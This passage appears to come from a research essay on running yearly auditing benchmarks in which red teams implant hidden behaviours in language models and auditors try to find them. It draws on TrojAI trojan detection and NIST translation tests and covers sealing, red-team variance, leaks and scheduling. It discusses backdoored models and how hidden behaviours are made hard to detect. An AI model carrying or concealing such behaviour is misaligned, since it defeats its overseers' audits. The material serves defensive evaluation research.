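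Every sealed target needs its own hidden behaviour, because an auditor who has met a behaviour in one slice will think of it in the next. The organisers should also avoid publishing a slice after using it. Researchers who study the 2026 slice will learn the habits of the teams that made the other 48 targets, so the 2027 slice will no longer test them on unfamiliar work. Truong, Wang and colleagues note in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* that NIST often keeps its face-recognition test data secret even after an evaluation ends. Secrecy doesn't completely solve the problem, because the auditors' developers still learn something from each round's results.

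The other weakness is that the targets will become dated. All 60 contain behaviours that people thought of in 2026 and implanted in 2026 base models using 2026 methods. By 2030, auditors might find 90% of these behaviours and still miss most of the ones red teams are creating then.

### How much the choice of red team matters

A held-out red team solves the problem of age, but red teams differ in skill. Nobody seems to have published a figure for how much, so this example assumes that the success rate against a team's targets varies across teams with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. With one new team a year, the choice of team alone gives the year-to-year change a standard error of √(10² + 10²), or about 14 points. With four new teams a year, the standard error falls to √(10²/4 + 10²/4), or about 7 points.

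Differences between individual targets add to this. With the same 35-point standard deviation as before, the standard error of the yearly change, in percentage points, is:

| Fresh targets a year | One new team a year | Four new teams a year |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 20 | 16 |
| 24 | 17 | 12 |
| 48 | 16 | 10 |
| No limit | 14 | 7 |

An organiser with money for 48 targets should therefore split them among four teams. Even an unlimited number of targets from one team leaves more uncertainty than 24 targets from four teams.

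Using a single new team also makes the result impossible to interpret. Suppose auditors find 50% of team A's behaviours in 2026 and 38% of team B's in 2027. Team B may be better at hiding behaviours than team A, or red teams in general may have improved over the year. Because the team and the year changed together, we can't tell from the scores which explanation is right.

Using several teams in the same year at least shows how much teams differ, but four teams give only a very rough estimate. If the estimated standard deviation is 10 points, the true value could be from about 6 to 37. After five years with four new teams each, the range narrows to about 7 to 15. The organisers also have to subtract the variation that comes from the targets. When each team makes only 12 targets, that variation alone would make equally skilled teams appear to differ by about 10 points.

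Inviting teams back helps more, because the organisers can then compare a team with itself. If the difficulty of a team's targets has a correlation of 0.7 from one year to the next, two returning teams give a standard error of about 5.5 points, which is lower than four new teams would give. But a returning team has had a year's practice, which makes its targets harder, and the auditors have had a year to learn its habits, which makes the targets easier. There is no reason to expect these effects to cancel.

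Including both returning and new red teams each year makes the effect of practice easier to spot. If the reference auditor does 15 points worse against the returning teams than it did a year earlier, but about as well against this year's newcomers as against last year's, the returning teams have probably improved with practice.

Organisers can also reduce differences between teams by giving every team the same brief, which would set the base model, the list of behaviours to choose from, the reading list, the number of drafts and the minimum strength of the behaviour. If a fixed brief cut the standard deviation between teams from 10 points to 6, four new teams a year would give a standard error of about 4 points instead of 7. But the brief might prevent a team from using a new idea for hiding a behaviour. A reasonable compromise is to have each team make half of its targets to the brief and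 half however it likes, and to report the two halves separately.

### What holding a team out protects against

Hiding the red team's work from auditors keeps scores only partly comparable from year to year, because the red team can still improve. It does stop auditors from fitting their tools to targets they know, which would otherwise push scores up every year without any improvement in auditing.

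A red team that starts work in 2029 can use a 2029 model to write its training data and can read everything published about auditing since 2026. Its members may also have made targets for other games. Auditors had not seen the new targets in the main sandbagging game, and they did much worse than in its trial, probably because the red team had had this kind of practice.

Some organisers make later targets harder on purpose. Mazeika (2023) describes a competition to detect hidden behaviours. One track of the first round rewarded entrants for making such behaviours hard to detect, and the organisers used the winning method to train models for the final round. This is a good way to test detectors against difficult targets, but a lower score in the final round would not mean that detection had become worse.

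Holding a team out therefore makes each year's score fair, but organisers still need the reference auditor to compare one year with another.

### TrojAI: locked test sets in a changing competition

The largest precedent is TrojAI, a programme on trojans that IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, began in 2019. A trojan is a hidden behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, report that testers led by NIST built 19,264 models for the programme's rounds, about half of them with trojans. Research teams wrote software to detect the trojans.

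In most rounds, NIST released a training set of models and kept two other sets sealed, a test set for scoring and a holdout set as a check. Teams could submit software roughly every 12 hours, so they could have learned about the test set by making small changes and watching the score. If they had, they would have done better on the test set than on the holdout set. Reese and colleagues looked for this in a round from February 2021 and found no significant difference. They did find that some detectors had overfitted to the training models. One team's early entries did very well on those models and poorly on both sealed sets.

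Locking the test set worked, but it didn't make one round comparable with the next. The organisers wanted the rounds to get harder. They also released fewer training models over time and replaced the main scoring measure. NIST warned on the leaderboard that a score applied only to the dataset the detector had run on.

For three rounds of image classifiers, from August 2020 to February 2021, the testers later ran each round's detectors on the other rounds' models. One team's August detectors did well on the August models but poorly on the February ones, while its February detectors did well on both. A rival's February detectors also did well on the February models but poorly on the two earlier sets. Both teams would have looked successful on the February leaderboard alone, although only the first had built detectors that worked more broadly.

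That success on the August models may still partly reflect practice on similar ones, because by February the teams had long had the August training set. Running the August detectors on the February models is the cleaner test, since nobody could have tuned them to models that did not exist yet.

The testers could make few other comparisons. A detector for image classifiers can't examine a language model, so they couldn't run detectors from most rounds on models from most other rounds. They also tried to run older detectors on image classifiers from September 2022, but the detectors couldn't load the new models because the software library PyTorch had changed. Organizers of an auditing series can avoid this by checking, before each round, that the reference auditor can open the new targets. A black-box auditor is less likely to have this problem because it only has to exchange text with the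 targets.

TrojAI also shows how narrow a locked test set can be. To qualify for one language-model round, a trojan had to work at least 95% of the time. Four teams' best detectors separated the trojaned models from the clean ones perfectly. The testers then tried the same detectors on 12 models that had missed the 95% requirement, and some detectors did little better than guessing. In an earlier round on question answering, though, weaker trojans had made little difference to most detectors' performance. The sets are small, but the results are a good reason not to assume that a high score on sealed targets carries over to slightly different ones.

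### NIST's progress tests for machine translation

NIST tried to measure change over time more directly through its evaluations of machine translation. In 2008 it gave teams a "Current" set and a "Progress" set of texts in both Arabic and Chinese. It released the correct translations of the Current set afterwards, but planned to use the Progress set again in later years (NIST, 2008). Once teams had submitted their translations, they had to delete the Progress texts and everything they had made from them. NIST mainly invited teams that had completed an earlier evaluation.

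It reused the Progress sets in 2009 and 2012. Scores run from 0 to 1 and measure how closely a translation matches human ones. NIST's *Official Release of Results* (2012) gives these for some of the returning teams:

| Team and language | 2008 | 2009 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBN, Arabic | 0.419 | 0.438 | 0.495 |
| University of Southern California, Arabic | 0.403 | 0.430 | 0.455 |
| University of Amsterdam, Arabic | – | 0.282 | 0.464 |
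| National Research Council Canada, Chinese | 0.248 | 0.281 | 0.337 |
| University of Southern California, Chinese | 0.299 | 0.323 | 0.319 |

The texts were identical, so NIST could treat a team's gain as real improvement on those texts. The 2009 version of the scoring software calculated the penalty for short translations differently, so NIST (2009) corrected for the change by rescoring the 2008 translations with that version.

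The organisers warned against using the results to compare teams, because of possible problems in processing the older texts. A single team's scores from different years were not always comparable either. In 2008, BBN and the University of Southern California each entered a combination of several translation systems, which usually raises the score, so their gains since then are probably larger than they look.

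The results also can't give one figure for the whole field. Only 6 of the 12 teams that translated Arabic in 2012 had an earlier score, and their gains from 2009 to 2012 ranged from 0.03 for the University of Southern California to 0.18 for Amsterdam. An auditing series that followed a single auditor could show either rapid progress or very little, depending on the auditor.

All the Progress texts came from July 2007, so NIST (2012) told teams to keep any text from that month out of their training data. This rule is useful for auditing too, because it is easier for an organiser to check a date than to search an entire training set. After the 2012 round, NIST gave the texts and reference translations to the participants and said it would not use them as a progress test again. The Linguistic Data Consortium then published them in *NIST 2008-2012 Open Machine Translation (OpenMT) Progress Test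 Sets* (2013).

NIST had an easier job than the organiser of an auditing game, because the Arabic news in its tests was not written to defeat translation software. Its method also relied on teams to delete files, and deletion is much harder to ensure when the entrant is an AI model running on another company's servers.

### Who should hold the answers

Truong and colleagues recommend keeping a test's content private and making its design public. For an auditing game, this means publishing the rules, the scoring method and the kinds of behaviour that red teams may implant, while hiding the targets and answers. They point out that every request to a hosted model sends test content to the company that runs the model, which may store it. An AI auditor's requests also contain the target's replies and usually the auditor's theory of what is wrong.

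In TrojAI, teams sent their software to NIST, which ran it on isolated machines with no internet connection. Organisers can protect sealed targets the same way when the auditor has open weights. For a hosted auditor, they need an agreement that the company won't keep the transcripts, and they should still treat any slice of targets the auditor has seen as exposed. Red teams can also leak answers if they use a hosted model to write the training data for a sealed target, because the company that runs the model then has a description of the hidden behaviour before the target is sealed.

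The people who hold the answers should have no stake in the results. Truong and colleagues raise this concern about Scale AI, which sells training data to AI developers and also ranks their models. A developer that enters its own auditor shouldn't hold the answers either. To show that nothing was changed later, the custodian can publish a cryptographic hash of each target and its answer on the day of sealing. A hash is a short string that changes if anyone alters the file. If the custodian adds random text to the answer before hashing it, the hash reveals nothing useful about the contents.

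Developers should register their auditors beforehand, and each auditor should get one scored attempt at each slice. According to Truong and colleagues, Meta reportedly tested 27 versions of Llama 4 on the public leaderboard Chatbot Arena and published only the best. If a developer did the same with 27 equally good auditors whose scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 5 points, the published score would on average be about 10 points too high.

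### What the targets cost

Sealing moves most of the work to the first year. Reese and colleagues put the training time for TrojAI's simpler models at 5 to 10 hours each on one high-end processor, so 60 would take 300 to 600 hours. Large language models take much longer. The testers also left 28,235 models out of the rounds. Some were surplus, but others missed the accuracy requirements, so a red team that has to deliver 60 targets should expect to train more than 60.

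People's time probably costs more than computing. At Marks's estimate of 1.5 to 3 months for a target like the one from March 2025, 60 targets would take at least 90 months of work. Organisers will therefore need largely automated recipes, as in AuditBench, with people checking the results. Storage is a minor expense, since 60 complete copies of a 70-billion-parameter model, at about 140 gigabytes each, take up about 8.4 terabytes.

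### After a leak

A leak can ruin a test. Truong and colleagues cite a 2023 check in which GPT-4 solved all ten older programming problems and none of the ten recent ones, which suggests that it had memorised the older ones.

The custodian should store each slice separately, with its own encryption key, so that one breach exposes only one slice. Making a spare slice of 12 at the start is also worthwhile. If the 2029 slice leaks, the organisers can use the spare, which differs in difficulty only by chance.

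If there is good evidence of a leak, the organisers should replace the leaked slice without waiting to see whether scores have risen. They could test for an effect by running the auditors on both the leaked slice and the spare, but the difference in scores has a standard error of about 10 points even when the slices are well balanced, so a leak that raised scores by 10 points could easily go unnoticed.

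If someone leaks the list of behaviours for the whole batch, the spare slice is no use either. The organisers should then end that trend line at the last year unaffected by the leak. They can still use the exposed targets with offline auditors whose training ended before the leak.

### A yearly schedule

Organisers can combine sealed and fresh targets with anchors. They can also seal part of each year's fresh batch until the following year, so that the stock of sealed targets doesn't consist only of old ones. From the second year, a round might look like this:

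| Targets | Number | Makers | Runs per target | Audits per auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed in 2026 | 12 | The four original teams | 16 | 192 |
| Held over from last year | 12 | Last year's four teams | 16 | 192 |
| Anchors | 12 | The four original teams | 64 | 768 |
| Fresh | 24 | Two returning teams and two new ones | 16 | 384 |

This comes to 1,536 audits for each auditor, or 3,072 for one current auditor and the reference auditor. The year's work would run as follows:

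1. In January, the organisers publish the brief, the scoring rules and their rule for dropping a leaked target. Developers register their auditors.
2. From February to May, each of the four red teams makes nine targets. The organisers check that every target shows its behaviour strongly enough, then randomly choose six from each team for this year and seal the other three until next year.
3. In June, developers hand over their auditors and can make no more changes. The organisers check that the reference auditor can open every target.
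4. In July, the organisers run all the audits in random order, without telling the auditors which kind of target they have.
5. In August, they grade the reports and publish a separate success rate for each row of the table, with its margin of error.
6. A year later, after using the held-over targets, they can publish that batch, leaving out the work of any team that is still taking part.

The held-over targets give the best measure of progress against recent red teaming. They come from the same teams and months as the 24 that last year's auditors investigated, so neither the choice of team nor a change in red teams' methods can affect the comparison. But because there are so few targets, the difference between the two years' results has a standard error of about 12 points.

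Suppose the success rate rises between 2026 and 2029 from 45% to 60% on the sealed targets and from 45% to 75% on the anchors, but stays at 45% on the fresh ones. The anchors have probably leaked or become familiar, so the 15-point rise on the sealed targets is the better estimate of progress against 2026 methods. Red teams seem to have improved enough to cancel that progress on fresh targets. The organisers can check this against the reference auditor's results. With only 12 sealed targets a year, they should wait for the 2030 slice before relying on that 15-point estimate.

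The original batch runs out in 2030. The organisers should have red teams make its replacement in 2029 and open the first slice in 2030, so that the same auditors investigate targets from both batches in the same round.
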